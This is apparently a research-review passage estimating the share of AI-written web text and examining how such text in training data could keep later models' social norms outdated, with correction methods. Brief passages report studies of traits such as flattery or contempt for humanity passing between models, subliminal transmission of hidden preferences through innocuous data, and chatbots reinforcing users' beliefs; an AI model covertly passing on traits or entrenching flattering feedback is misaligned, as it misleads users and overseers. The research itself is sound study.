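AI detectors are programs that look for patterns more common in AI-written text than in human writing. They can miss AI-written pages or wrongly flag human-written ones. *Sensitivity* is the share of AI-written pages that a detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of human-written pages that it doesn't flag. A detector with a specificity of 0.95 wrongly flags 5% of human-written pages, which produces many false flags when most pages are human-written.

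If both rates are known, a standard correction recovers the true share:

true share = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share is

(0.10 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 6.25%

Nearly half of the flagged pages would be human-written. The correction can also raise an estimate. With a specificity of 0.99 and the same sensitivity, the true share would be 0.09 / 0.84, or 10.7%, because the AI-written pages the detector missed would outnumber the human-written pages it wrongly flagged.

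AI-text detectors can do worse on web pages than in their developers' tests. Visokay and colleagues mainly used Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram, set to flag about 1% of the human-written English texts in a test collection. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages in English and another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, so the detector may have been reacting to page templates. The researchers also ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of these pages. It flagged 2, while the free version had flagged 1,593, so nearly all of the free version's flags must have been mistakes.

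A second detector can help, since unrelated detectors tend to make different mistakes. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) ran two detectors on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. The first flagged 156 articles and the second flagged 96, including 45 that both flagged. On articles from before March 2022, the first flagged 39 and the second flagged 31, with none in common. The paper estimated that 4.36% of the new articles contained substantial AI-written text.

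### What the fuller model adds

Visokay and colleagues estimated each detector's error rates and the share of AI-written text together, in a single statistical model. The simple correction assumes that a detector has the same sensitivity and specificity everywhere, but this model lets specificity vary with a page's language, length, domain type and centrality. The researchers estimated specificity mostly from the 30 crawls before 2022, when almost every flag was an error. They estimated sensitivity from collections of texts known to be AI-written. The results differed between collections (Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the English texts), and the model's margins of error account for those differences. The researchers then weighted the results to match the makeup of each full crawl.

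The model also allows the detectors' accuracy to change once, after 2021. The estimate depends on this assumption more than its narrow interval suggests. Across 15 versions of the model that kept the assumption, the estimate for August 2026 stayed between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no change in accuracy gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a smaller trial, the researchers let specificity drift gradually, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They could not determine from the data which assumption was right. If people have begun to write more like chatbots, for instance, a detector would flag more human-written pages each year, and the number of AI-written pages would appear to grow faster than it did.

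The gradual version also implied that AI-written text had recently become less common, which is hard to believe. The true figure is therefore probably closer to 24% than to 9%, but the uncertainty is more than about one percentage point either way.

The second detector, Binoculars, helped less than the researchers had hoped. It scored only pages with some English. In recent crawls, it flagged 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, and by the model's estimate it was close to useless on web pages. The estimate of AI-written text therefore depends largely on one detector.

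### Estimates that count other things

Other recent estimates range from 9% to 50%, mostly because researchers counted different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, covers only English-language pages. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing firm Graphite, counts new articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examines the press, and *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) classifies whole websites. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) examines the pages that ChatGPT cites when it searches the web.

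| Source | What it counts | AI share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages, old and new | 24% | August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages, old and new | 10% | July 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | July 2026 |
| Graphite | New English articles that are mostly AI-written | 50% | Early 2026 |
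| Russell and colleagues | New articles in American newspapers | 9% | Summer 2025 |
| He, Govindan and colleagues | Newly archived websites that are mostly AI-written | 21% | January to July 2026 |
| Druck and Smith | Pages cited by ChatGPT | 43% | June 2026 |

Much of any web crawl is older than ChatGPT, so the AI-written share must be higher among new pages than among all pages. The share among new pages can level off while the overall share keeps rising. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles reached about 50% in early 2025 and then stayed there. Suppose new pages replace a fifth of a crawl every year, and half of them are AI-written. If 10% of the crawl is AI-written at the start, that share rises to 18% after one year and 24.4% after two.

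In this example the rise slows from 8 points to 6.4, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up. AI use may have spread to pages other than articles, such as product descriptions, or site owners may be rewriting old pages. A decline in the detector's specificity could also explain part of the speedup.

It is harder to explain why Bestvater and colleagues found that 10% of pages were AI-written when Visokay and colleagues found 33% for English-only pages. Both used Open Pangram and Common Crawl. But Bestvater and colleagues reported the raw share of flagged pages and set no minimum length. According to the methodology that Pew Research Center published with the study, they also ran the detector on each page's full body text, which can include menus and footers. Their settings flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so false positives can't have inflated the result much.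 If the detector caught 70% of AI-written pages, the standard correction would raise 10% to 13%.

Visokay and colleagues tried to reconcile the figures by calculating that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages if they kept short pages and menus, as Pew did. That whole range is above Pew's 10%, although they describe it as bracketing that figure, so some of the gap remains unexplained. The two studies agree better on where AI-written text is. In Pew's samples from early 2026, it was about twice as common on .com sites as on .org sites, and much rarer on .edu and .gov sites.

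Pew's figure of 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release is lower than Graphite's 50% partly because it covers more than three years, including 2023, when AI-written pages were less common. Only 10% to 15% of pages in Pew's samples had a publication date in their code, and those pages may not be typical of the rest.

**New articles.** Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 articles and averaged the results. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. On average, the detectors also missed fewer than 2% of AI-written articles, but a model had written each of those directly from a summary, and Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had reworked. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles now mix human and AI writing, so any division into two groups is rough. Graphite also included only pages with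 a hidden tag identifying them as articles. Publishers often add such tags to help search engines, so the sample may lean towards sites that write for search traffic.

Russell and colleagues ran Pangram's commercial detector on 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers and found that 9.1% were partly or wholly AI-written. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 28% for weather reports but only about 5% for articles on crime or religion, which are more likely to express social norms.

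Opinion pieces are an exception. In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles from the same period. Many of the flagged pieces were by prominent guests, including senators and chief executives.

AI use was more common in non-English newspaper articles (31%) than in English ones (8%), the reverse of the pattern on the wider web. About four fifths of the non-English articles were in Spanish, from American outlets that may use AI to translate. We can infer little from these articles about pages written in Spain or Japan, so the two findings can both be right.

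He, Govindan and colleagues combined Binoculars scores from 15 pages of each website and classed a site as AI-dominated only if nearly all its informational prose appeared AI-written. Combining pages reduced the share of human-written sites wrongly flagged to 0.12%. Among sites first archived in late 2022, 2% were AI-dominated. The share rose to 25% for sites first archived in early 2025, then fell to 21% for those first archived in 2026.

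The dip is probably an artifact of the detection method. In September 2026, the researchers made 67 sites with the latest version of a commercial website builder, and their method missed all of them. It also missed sites written by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector caught all 67, but the researchers estimated that using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. They therefore treat 21% as a minimum. These missed sites also help explain why Binoculars added so little to the page count by Visokay and colleagues.

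Four fifths of the AI-dominated sites were clearly run to make money, and few were personal sites. A single advertising account was behind 18 recipe and lifestyle sites that look like independent publications to a crawler. These sites had over 290,000 posts, all under the names of invented authors.

Druck and Smith, who both work for Graphite, found that the share of pages cited by ChatGPT that were written by AI rose from 38.9% in January 2026 to 42.7% in June. Most of the questions they chose asked for comparisons of products, businesses or other named things, and marketers write pages to answer such questions. For other questions, the June figure was 27.5%. ChatGPT reads the cited pages while answering, and they need not be in its training corpus.

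The estimates are not fully independent. The figures for crawled pages, new articles and newspapers rely wholly or partly on Open Pangram or related commercial detectors, so a blind spot shared by these detectors would affect several estimates at once. Two of the newspaper study's authors also work for Pangram.

### From pages on the web to text in a corpus

Longer pages contribute more words to training data. If the long, medium and short pages in the August 2026 crawl averaged 800, 220 and 100 words, about 28% of the words would be on pages with AI-written text, rather than 24%. But people may have written much of the text on those pages, so the share of words written by a model could be lower than either figure.

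Most corpora also combine many crawls. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that roughly 4%, 8%, 15% and 22% of pages in the crawls from 2023 to 2026 contained AI-written text. If a developer took equal amounts of text from each year since 2013, the average would be about 3.5%, counting the years before 2023 as zero. A developer who used only 2026 crawls would start with more than six times that share, so favoring recent text to reduce temporal skew also brings in more AI-written text.

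Filtering could change these shares considerably. Of 50 million pages that He, Govindan and colleagues took from crawls since 2020, only 27% were in English, had at least 200 tokens and passed the quality filter made for the Dolma corpus. If 24% of pages are AI-written, they will make up 39% of what remains if they pass a filter twice as often as human-written pages, and 14% if they pass half as often. AI-written prose is usually grammatical and well punctuated, so it could easily pass rules like those used for C4 more often than average, but removing near-duplicates might remove a larger share of it than of human-written text.

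Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on two filtered corpora, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, and averaged the probability it gave that each document was AI-written. In both corpora, the average was flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply. So did the frequency of four telltale expressions, including "delve" and "rich tapestry". The filters clearly let some AI-written text through. But Thomas and colleagues did not correct for the detector's errors, so the trend can't be used to calculate what share of each corpus is AI-written. They also did not compare how often human and AI-written pages pass the filters.

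### Accidental and deliberate AI text

Some corpora also contain AI-written text that their developers added on purpose, usually called *synthetic data*. In Nemotron-CC, this material is separate from the ordinary web pages. Thomas and colleagues used only the web pages and left out translated text, so the rise they found reflects what the crawler collected, not what Nemotron-CC's developers generated.

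A developer who generates synthetic text knows which model wrote it, when, and from what instructions. The developer can also decide how much to include, or remove it later. Developers usually lack this information and control when they collect AI text by accident. Two pages from the same week in 2026 may come from models released years apart, and publishers seldom mention which model they used. Russell and colleagues read 200 newspaper articles that the detector had flagged, and only 7 disclosed the use of AI.

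A familiar web address is also an unreliable sign of human writing. He, Govindan and colleagues examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14% of them, the later pages scored as clearly more machine-like, compared with 1% when the researchers shuffled the dates at random. One site about employee benefits kept the same author name and subjects, while its posts became shorter and more formulaic. A developer who trusted that site because of its record before 2022 would now be collecting AI-written text under a human byline.

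## What does AI-written text do to the norms of later models?

Suppose the owner of a wedding website asks a chatbot in 2026 who should pay for the reception, and publishes the answer. The page is dated 2026, but the model learned about weddings from text people wrote over many years, so the advice may be older than the page. If many such pages enter the next training corpus, a researcher who counts text by date will overestimate how current its norms are.

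In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay and colleagues expect AI-written text to give earlier models increasing influence over the norms of newer ones, but they did not test this.

### How far behind would models fall?

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. It assumes a series of models, each trained partly on text from the one before. A share *a* of each model's training text repeats the previous model's norm, and the rest comes from people who express the current norm. Society's norm moves by *d* per generation. The lag is the distance between society's norm and the model's.

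When developers train a new model, the previous model's text is behind by its old lag plus *d*, because society has moved on since. The human text is not behind at all. Averaging the two gives

new lag = *a* × (old lag + *d*)

After enough generations the lag stops changing. Setting the new lag equal to the old one gives

lag = *a* × *d* / (1 − *a*)

The table starts from a model with no lag and gives the results as multiples of *d*.

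| Share of AI text (*a*) | Lag after one generation | Lag after three generations | Lag in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.95 | 4 |

If approval of some conduct rises by 2 points per generation, models settle about 0.6 points behind when AI wrote 24% of their training text, and 8 points behind when it wrote 80%.

The 24% share matches the August 2026 crawl, but it would be only about 3.5% in a corpus that draws equally on every year since 2013. The lag would then be less than 4% of one generation's change, too small for any survey to detect. If the formula is roughly right, AI text is still a minor cause of outdated norms compared with old human text.

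The lag from AI text adds to any lag that old human text causes. The lag from AI text also doubles if that text comes from models two generations back, as some of it must, since publishers don't all switch to the newest model.

The formula leaves out several factors. Developers filter their text, and post-training can move a model towards or away from current norms whatever its corpus contains. People may also repeat a chatbot's phrasing or views in their own writing. For a given norm, the relevant figure is the share of AI text among the pages from which a model learns that norm, which could be well below the overall share because so many AI-written pages are commercial.

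Each kind of text a model trains on may mostly affect the model's output of that same kind. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained small models on a mixture of Reddit posts, tweets and Wikipedia paragraphs, including text from earlier models in the series. They found 21 links between properties of the human text and how much the models' output deteriorated. Only 3 of these linked one kind of text to another, such as tweets to Wikipedia paragraphs. The experiment measured quality and variety rather than norms, but if norms behave in the same way, a large number of AI-written product pages would have little effect on a model's advice about manners.

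### Do models pass on what they express?

The formula assumes that a model faithfully repeats the norm in its predecessor's text. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this assumption in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They fine-tuned a model on a few examples of a trait, such as flattery, contempt for humanity or pessimism about Nvidia's share price. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on text that the fine-tuned model generated, trained another fresh copy on that copy's text, and so on for several rounds.

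The traits usually held steady or faded. In only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents, the format closest to web pages, did a trait rise by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In a similar test with chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started from 24 examples and nearly vanished when they started from 26. The text usually got worse as a trait grew, and one model ended up producing little except lucky emojis.

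Roe and colleagues find this reassuring, since it suggests that harmful traits will seldom snowball. It is less reassuring for outdated norms, which can cause a lag just by persisting. With enough examples, a trait persisted for at least 20 rounds. If norms fade instead, the formula overstates the lag. The experiments were very small, with at most about a thousand examples in the rounds the paper describes, and the traits were more unusual than ordinary social norms, such as those about weddings.

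Stereotypes can grow when models train on AI-written text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written professional biographies. In each of five rounds, the model wrote new biographies and they trained it further on those. After each round, they tested how unevenly it recognized the occupations of men and women in real biographies.

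When the model completed biographies from their first 30 tokens, the gap between the sexes rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 after two rounds and then fell back to 13.5. By that point the model's score on a general knowledge test had dropped from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would give, so the smaller gap is weak evidence of fairness. The model's preference for stereotypes on CrowS-Pairs, the test made of paired sentences, showed no clear trend in either version.

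Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general ability declines. The first round supports this, since the gap grew by about 3 points while the knowledge score fell by less than 2. Later rounds are harder to interpret. Roe and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ze Wang and colleagues, in which GPT-2's political bias grew as it was trained repeatedly on its own political articles. Both models are small, and tests that use almost only AI-written text are much more extreme than anything that has happened to a web corpus so far.

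Text may also pass on attitudes it never mentions. In a 2025 study, Cloud and colleagues told a model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. After they fine-tuned another copy of the model on only these numbers, it was more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal. They called this subliminal learning. If it happened in pretraining, removing outdated opinions from AI text would not be enough to keep later models from learning them.

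In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on narrow conditions. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common way to save computing power, and disappeared when they adjusted all the model's parameters, as developers do in pretraining. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. In one test, a model trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training and in 13% when there was none, compared with 9% before training.

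Web pages don't come with a fixed system prompt, so social norms are unlikely to spread this way. But Nief and colleagues studied only a few open models and preferences for things like animals and bands, and they did not pretrain a model on such text. AI-written pages that openly give outdated advice are the more obvious concern.

### What happens to rare views?

A model trained on AI text could also lose views that few people hold. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) popularized the term *model collapse* for the damage that builds up when models learn from each other's output. They note that rare content, which disappears first, often concerns marginalized groups.

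Rare views can disappear from AI-written text by chance alone. If one document in 10,000 expresses a view and a model generates 10,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them will express it. A later model trained only on those documents could not learn the view.

Shumailov and colleagues showed the process with a small language model and text from Wikipedia. By the ninth generation after the original, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. But when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

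*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of model collapse in the research and argues that the most alarming predictions depend on replacing all the data in every round of training. In practice, developers keep human text, and AI text accumulates beside it on the web. Under those conditions, errors on human text stop growing. The researchers calculated that, in the simplest mathematical version of collapse, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse. The researchers still expect some rare content to disappear, but don't know how much or how fast.

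For minority views, bad luck in sampling is probably less important than the tendency of models to favor the most common answer. Suppose a share *v* of people hold a view, and models express it only *k* times as often as it appears in their training text. Its share of the corpus then settles at

(1 − *a*) × *v* / (1 − *a* × *k*)

With *v* at 10%, *k* at 0.2 and an AI share of 24%, the view makes up about 8% of the corpus and 1.6% of the model's answers. It would make up only 2% of answers with no AI text at all, so almost all of the loss comes from the model favoring common views, and feedback through the web adds little. At an AI share of 80%, the view would fall to 2.4% of the corpus and 0.5% of answers. These figures are invented, and real models may favor common views more or less strongly.

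Kovač and colleagues provide some evidence about actual opinions. They trained 20 successive generations of models on tweets by US senators, adding new human tweets along the way, and used a language model to rate each generated tweet on a left-to-right political scale. The models still wrote about politics, but tweets at both extremes became rarer and neutral ones more common.

The average position became more moderate in models trained on strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing tweets. It moved further left in models that started with moderately left-wing tweets, and ended up on the left in those that started with moderately right-wing tweets. A drift towards a point slightly left of center would explain all of these changes, but Kovač and colleagues did not test that explanation. If that explanation is right, AI text preserves an older norm and also adds the models' own leaning.

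Training on AI-written text may harm some groups more than others. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites earlier work in which feedback loops reduced the representation of minority groups most. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that speakers of languages with little online text, and marginalized communities, could be harmed earlier and more severely. That argument is plausible, but it is based on the rarity of their text, and not on measurements of their norms in successive models.

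Rare views include new ones. Almost nobody defended same-sex marriage in print until a few decades before many countries legalized it, and a model that drops uncommon opinions would have dropped that one. Losing rare text could therefore increase the lag for the norms that are starting to change, an effect the lag formula doesn't include. It could also remove the little a model has learned about how people thought in the distant past.

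### One character in many models

In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing search engine had a chatbot that sometimes called itself Sydney and spoke unusually frankly about its relationship to people. Microsoft changed the system within weeks, but by then users had posted its conversations online, and journalists and bloggers had written about them. This text entered the training data of later models.

*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026) collects 4,536 animal fables from 12 models, though it names only 11, for others to study. Each model wrote fables with no system prompt, with Bing's original instructions, and with only the sentence "You are Sydney". A model that has learned nothing about Sydney would get little information from that last prompt.

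Newer models could imitate Sydney from the name alone. The original Sydney often repeated short sentences with nearly the same structure, probably because of a badly chosen setting in Microsoft's system. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played Sydney, it wrote that way too, although it has no such fault. It had apparently learned to imitate a quirk of another company's product.

The corpus gives examples of this but doesn't measure how common it is. It includes output from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, versions of which ran the original chatbot, and from models trained after Sydney became famous. Researchers could check whether the newer models' output resembles the real conversations more closely. So far the evidence concerns style and a character that models play on request. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received Bing's full original instructions, it pointed out that it was Claude but still wrote the fable.

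Sydney is also an unusual case because people wrote so much about it. An ordinary AI-written page about wedding etiquette has no famous name attached, so a later model will probably absorb its advice along with other advice on the subject. That might make the page's influence harder to notice, call up or remove.

### Feedback through users

The calculations so far assume that people's norms change independently of what models tell them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if models influence those norms. A user tells a chatbot an opinion, the developer trains the model on it, and the chatbot repeats it to the user, who mistakes it for independent confirmation. The user becomes more confident, and the developer then trains the model on the stronger opinion.

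In their mathematical version, people and an AI are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. With *N* participants in total, including the AI, the group settles confidently on a wrong answer if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to meet the condition. But the people in this version never talk to each other and never realize that the AI is learning from them. Qiu and colleagues point out that trust tends to fall as a group grows, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for a chatbot with a billion users. A social norm also has no fixed true value to estimate, so the result applies to norms only by analogy.

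The researchers also simulated 100 people who consulted an AI authority about four disputed topics, such as whether a falling population is a good thing. In every case the group converged on a fairly extreme position. The same small model, GPT-4.1 nano, played both the people and the authority, and the researchers told each simulated person how much to trust the authority. Real users are likely to be more stubborn than the simulated ones.

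The real-world evidence is weaker. Qiu and colleagues studied nearly 840,000 conversations that people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages narrowed among those using GPT-4 and widened among those using GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could examine. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The narrowing may also mean that users raised fewer subjects but disagreed about them as much as before. Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage evidence.

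If people's own writing moves a share *c* of the way towards the previous model's norm, then *a* in the lag formula becomes *a* + *c* × (1 − *a*). Nobody knows the real value of *c*, but if it is 10% and the AI share is 24%, the long-run lag rises from 0.32 to 0.46 of a generation's change. The lag is now measured from where opinion would have gone without the models.

Preference training could strengthen the loop. In a further experiment, Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained the same model to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original. This time the model's traits reliably grew, while its answers often stayed coherent. When each round started from the original model instead, the growth mostly disappeared. The experiment assumes that users always prefer the newest model, which is extreme, but it suggests that a company runs a greater risk of amplifying traits if it keeps updating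 one model on users' ratings than if it trains each new model from scratch.

Feedback can also occur without any training. Druck and Smith had models answer questions using web pages, turned the answers into new articles, and added these to the pages for the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. Even one article of its own could start this feedback, because the model cited its own work more than other pages of similar quality. Most of the questions were about things like the best streamers on Twitch, and no new human pages appeared during the simulations. Still, an AI-written page about manners could influence answers the week it goes online, long before a developer trains on it.

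### When AI text is better than what it replaces

AI text can make a corpus more or less outdated, depending on which human writing it replaces. In the invented corpus described at the start, approval was 30% in the oldest text, 52% on average and 70% in the most recent. Suppose a model's text expresses the average. Replacing the oldest tenth of the corpus with that text would raise average approval by 2.2 points, while replacing the most recent tenth would lower it by 1.8 points.

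Chatbots may also express newer norms than their corpora contain, as GPT-4's flattering descriptions of African Americans suggest. If post-training moves every model *p* points in the direction society is going, the formula becomes

lag = (*a* × *d* − *p*) / (1 − *a*)

With *a* at 24% and *d* at 2 points, a push of half a point per generation cancels the lag, and a push of one point puts the models 0.7 points ahead of society. AI-written pages would then spread the preferences of developers and raters instead of old norms. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether people later come to agree with those preferences. The push would also help only with norms that post-training affects. For example, post-training has done little to reduce dialect prejudice.

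Developers can choose these values openly. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model add short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. In each comment, the model assessed the preceding text against a written list of principles, which the researchers call a constitution. The comments made up only about 0.55% of the training text.

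They then pretrained models with 3 billion parameters. The training text included the comments throughout pretraining for some models, only near the end for others, and not at all for the rest. All received the same post-training. In unfamiliar moral dilemmas, models trained on the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. The other models, including those trained on the comments late, ranked learning and creativity highest. Models with early comments also chose risky actions less often than models with late ones, by about 19 percentage points at this size and 4 points in a smaller version.

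This is the strongest evidence here that AI text in pretraining can change a model's values, and it took much less text than the lag formula would suggest. But a special marker came before every comment, and post-training then taught the chatbot to answer in the same voice. When Minder and colleagues used post-training examples that did not match, the benefits shrank. Ordinary AI-written web pages have neither advantage, so they would probably have far less effect if they made up half a percent of the pretraining text.

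The method could in principle teach a model current social norms, although Minder and colleagues used it for principles such as honesty, which change slowly. Someone would have to decide what the current norms are and revise the constitution as they change. The model that writes the comments also has its own training corpus, and older assumptions from it could enter the comments on matters the constitution doesn't cover.

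## How can the skew be corrected, and at what cost?

A developer who wants a model to reflect the norms of 2026 can change the mix of training text, change how the model trains on it, or give the finished model newer evidence when someone asks a question. Researchers have tried all three, but nearly always to keep facts current. Methods for updating facts are easy to score because a question such as who runs the Federal Reserve has a right answer for each year. Researchers have no comparable set of right answers for norms, so most of the evidence applies to norms only by analogy.

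### Changing the mix of text

To favor recent text, a developer first has to know which text is recent. For news this is fairly easy, since a page's address or code often includes the publication date. For most other pages, software can estimate a date from the wording, but it may date a page too early if the writer's style is old-fashioned.

Even with perfect dates, reweighting corrects the average slowly. In the invented corpus from the first section, 30% of the text is recent and average approval is 52%, against 70% today. If the developer counts the recent text twice, the average rises only to 56%. To bring it within 5 points of today's figure, the developer would have to count recent text almost ten times, or discard about nine tenths of everything older. Discarding that text would also remove most of what the model could have learned about history, medicine and other subjects.

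Training on recent text last is a cheaper way to correct the skew. *TiC-LM* trained models with 3 billion parameters on the crawl from May 2013 and then updated them with each of the 113 later crawls. In the smaller runs, that first crawl supplied half of the tokens. Even so, models that saw only new text in each update became much worse at predicting the older crawls within a few years. Recent training can therefore outweigh a larger amount of earlier training.

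To limit this forgetting, the researchers mixed older text into every update. When they took a fixed share of each update from the newest month and spread the rest over earlier months, the models nearly matched a series retrained from scratch every two years, using 2.6 times less computing. Giving every month an equal share worked less well. By the last update, each month supplied less than 1% of the tokens, and the models fell behind on new text.

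Some forgetting of social norms might be welcome. Old text made the models worse at answering questions about fast-changing subjects, such as the PyTorch programming library, but helped with stable ones, such as mathematics. If norms behave the same way, no single mixture will suit both remote work, where opinion changed quickly, and thanking a host, where it has hardly changed. This is a guess, because the experiment measured prediction.

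### Removing AI-written text

Filtering out AI-written pages works against the attempt to add recent text, because all of those pages are recent. Suppose 30% of a corpus dates from after 2022, and a filter removes 15% of that part as AI-written. The recent share falls to

(30 − 4.5) / (100 − 4.5) ≈ 26.7%

The developer can restore the 30% by counting each remaining recent page about 1.18 times, so the lost share is easy to repair.

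It is less clear that removing the AI-written pages helps. Suppose approval of a norm is 70% in recent human writing, 44% in older writing, and 52% in the AI-written pages, which repeat the earlier corpus average. Filtering out those pages leaves average approval at about 51%, because they were already close to the average. Restoring the share of recent text afterwards raises the average to 52%.

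The filter's mistakes could matter more than the share of text lost. A filter based on the free detector that Visokay and colleagues used would remove a good deal of recent writing by bilingual people. The more accurate commercial version costs too much to run on billions of pages.

Filtering in general may also help large models less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that filtering matters less as developers use more computing power for training, though it still helps when computing power is scarce. The experiments used web text from before 2023, which probably contains little AI writing, and did not examine norms.

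### Labeling text with its date

Another approach keeps the old text and gives the model its date. A model trained on one article in which LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers, and another in which he plays for the Lakers, may end up with low confidence in either answer. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022) proposed a remedy in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, which was to begin each training passage with a label such as "year: 2014".

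Dhingra and colleagues trained versions of Google's T5 model further on news from 2010 to 2018, with equal numbers of articles from each year, and compared models trained with and without labels giving each article's year. They tested the models on sentences with a blank whose correct answer changes over time, such as the club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. The model without labels scored 26.6 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer, and the model with labels scored 28.2. Nine separate models, one per year, scored 27.3 and needed nine times as many parameters. Labels did not help the smallest model and helped the largest most, raising its score from 28.4 to 30.5. The labeled model could also be updated with later news in a thirtieth of the training steps needed for a full retraining, without becoming less accurate about earlier years.

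Date labels let a model learn a separate approval rate for each period instead of one weighted average, so the share of old text in the corpus should matter less. That would be useful for norms, but the experiment tested only facts. It also relied on news articles with known dates, and most of the web has no reliable dates.

*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also uses separate models, training one on each two-year slice of a corpus running from 2013 to 2024 and combining their predictions. For a question about 2018, the system switches off every model trained on later text. This cut errors caused by later information by up to 15%, again in a test of facts. A question about the present leaves all the models switched on, including the one trained on text from 2013, so the design does less to keep old text from influencing answers about the present.

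### Moving a trained model to a chosen year

Developers can also adjust a model that they have already trained on mixed text. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned T5 on text from a single year and subtracted the original weights (the model's parameters):

time vector = weights after training on one year − original weights

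Adding the vector back to the original model makes it better at text from that year. Averaging two vectors produces a usable model for the years between them. On a task of identifying political affiliation in text from 2015 to 2020, models tuned to the first and last years scored about 0.69 and 0.70 on the years in between. The average of the two scored 0.78, and models tuned to the right year scored 0.83. In predicting news text, the average did only slightly better than the models tuned to the first and last years.

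Averaging a model of the 1920s with one of the 1970s could approximate the decades that open book collections mostly lack, but the result is a good estimate only if opinion moved fairly steadily. If people changed their minds about a norm abruptly in the late 1960s, the averaged model would be too modern for 1950. Nylund and colleagues did not test norms or gaps of that length.

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) has more direct evidence that a model can contain newer information than its answers suggest. Its dataset has 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 had training text up to September 2022, but its answers were most accurate for 2019. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, without mentioning the year, improved its score for 2022 by up to 62%. Doing the same with 2010 answers nearly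 tripled its score for 2010.

Zhao and colleagues picked questions the model could already answer correctly at least some of the time, so the training mostly taught it which of its answers to prefer. The same approach might work for norms, but a developer would need thousands of questions with known answers for a given year. The largest set of World Values Survey questions that Liu and colleagues used had 144.

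Newer methods, known as steering, alter the model's internal activity while it runs and leave its weights unchanged. *TARDIS* (2025) runs text from two periods through the model, averages the activity for each, and adds the difference between the averages to the model's activity whenever the model is in use. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) applies steering to facts that change from year to year.

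In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing norms. They steered models towards earlier eras of English and Chinese and report that the output took on the moral outlook of the time as well as its vocabulary. Their evidence for the moral outlook is a few sample passages, while their measurements cover matters such as whether the model mentions anything later than the chosen era. The method is also far too coarse to correct the skew in web text, because its "modern" English era runs from 1700 to the present.

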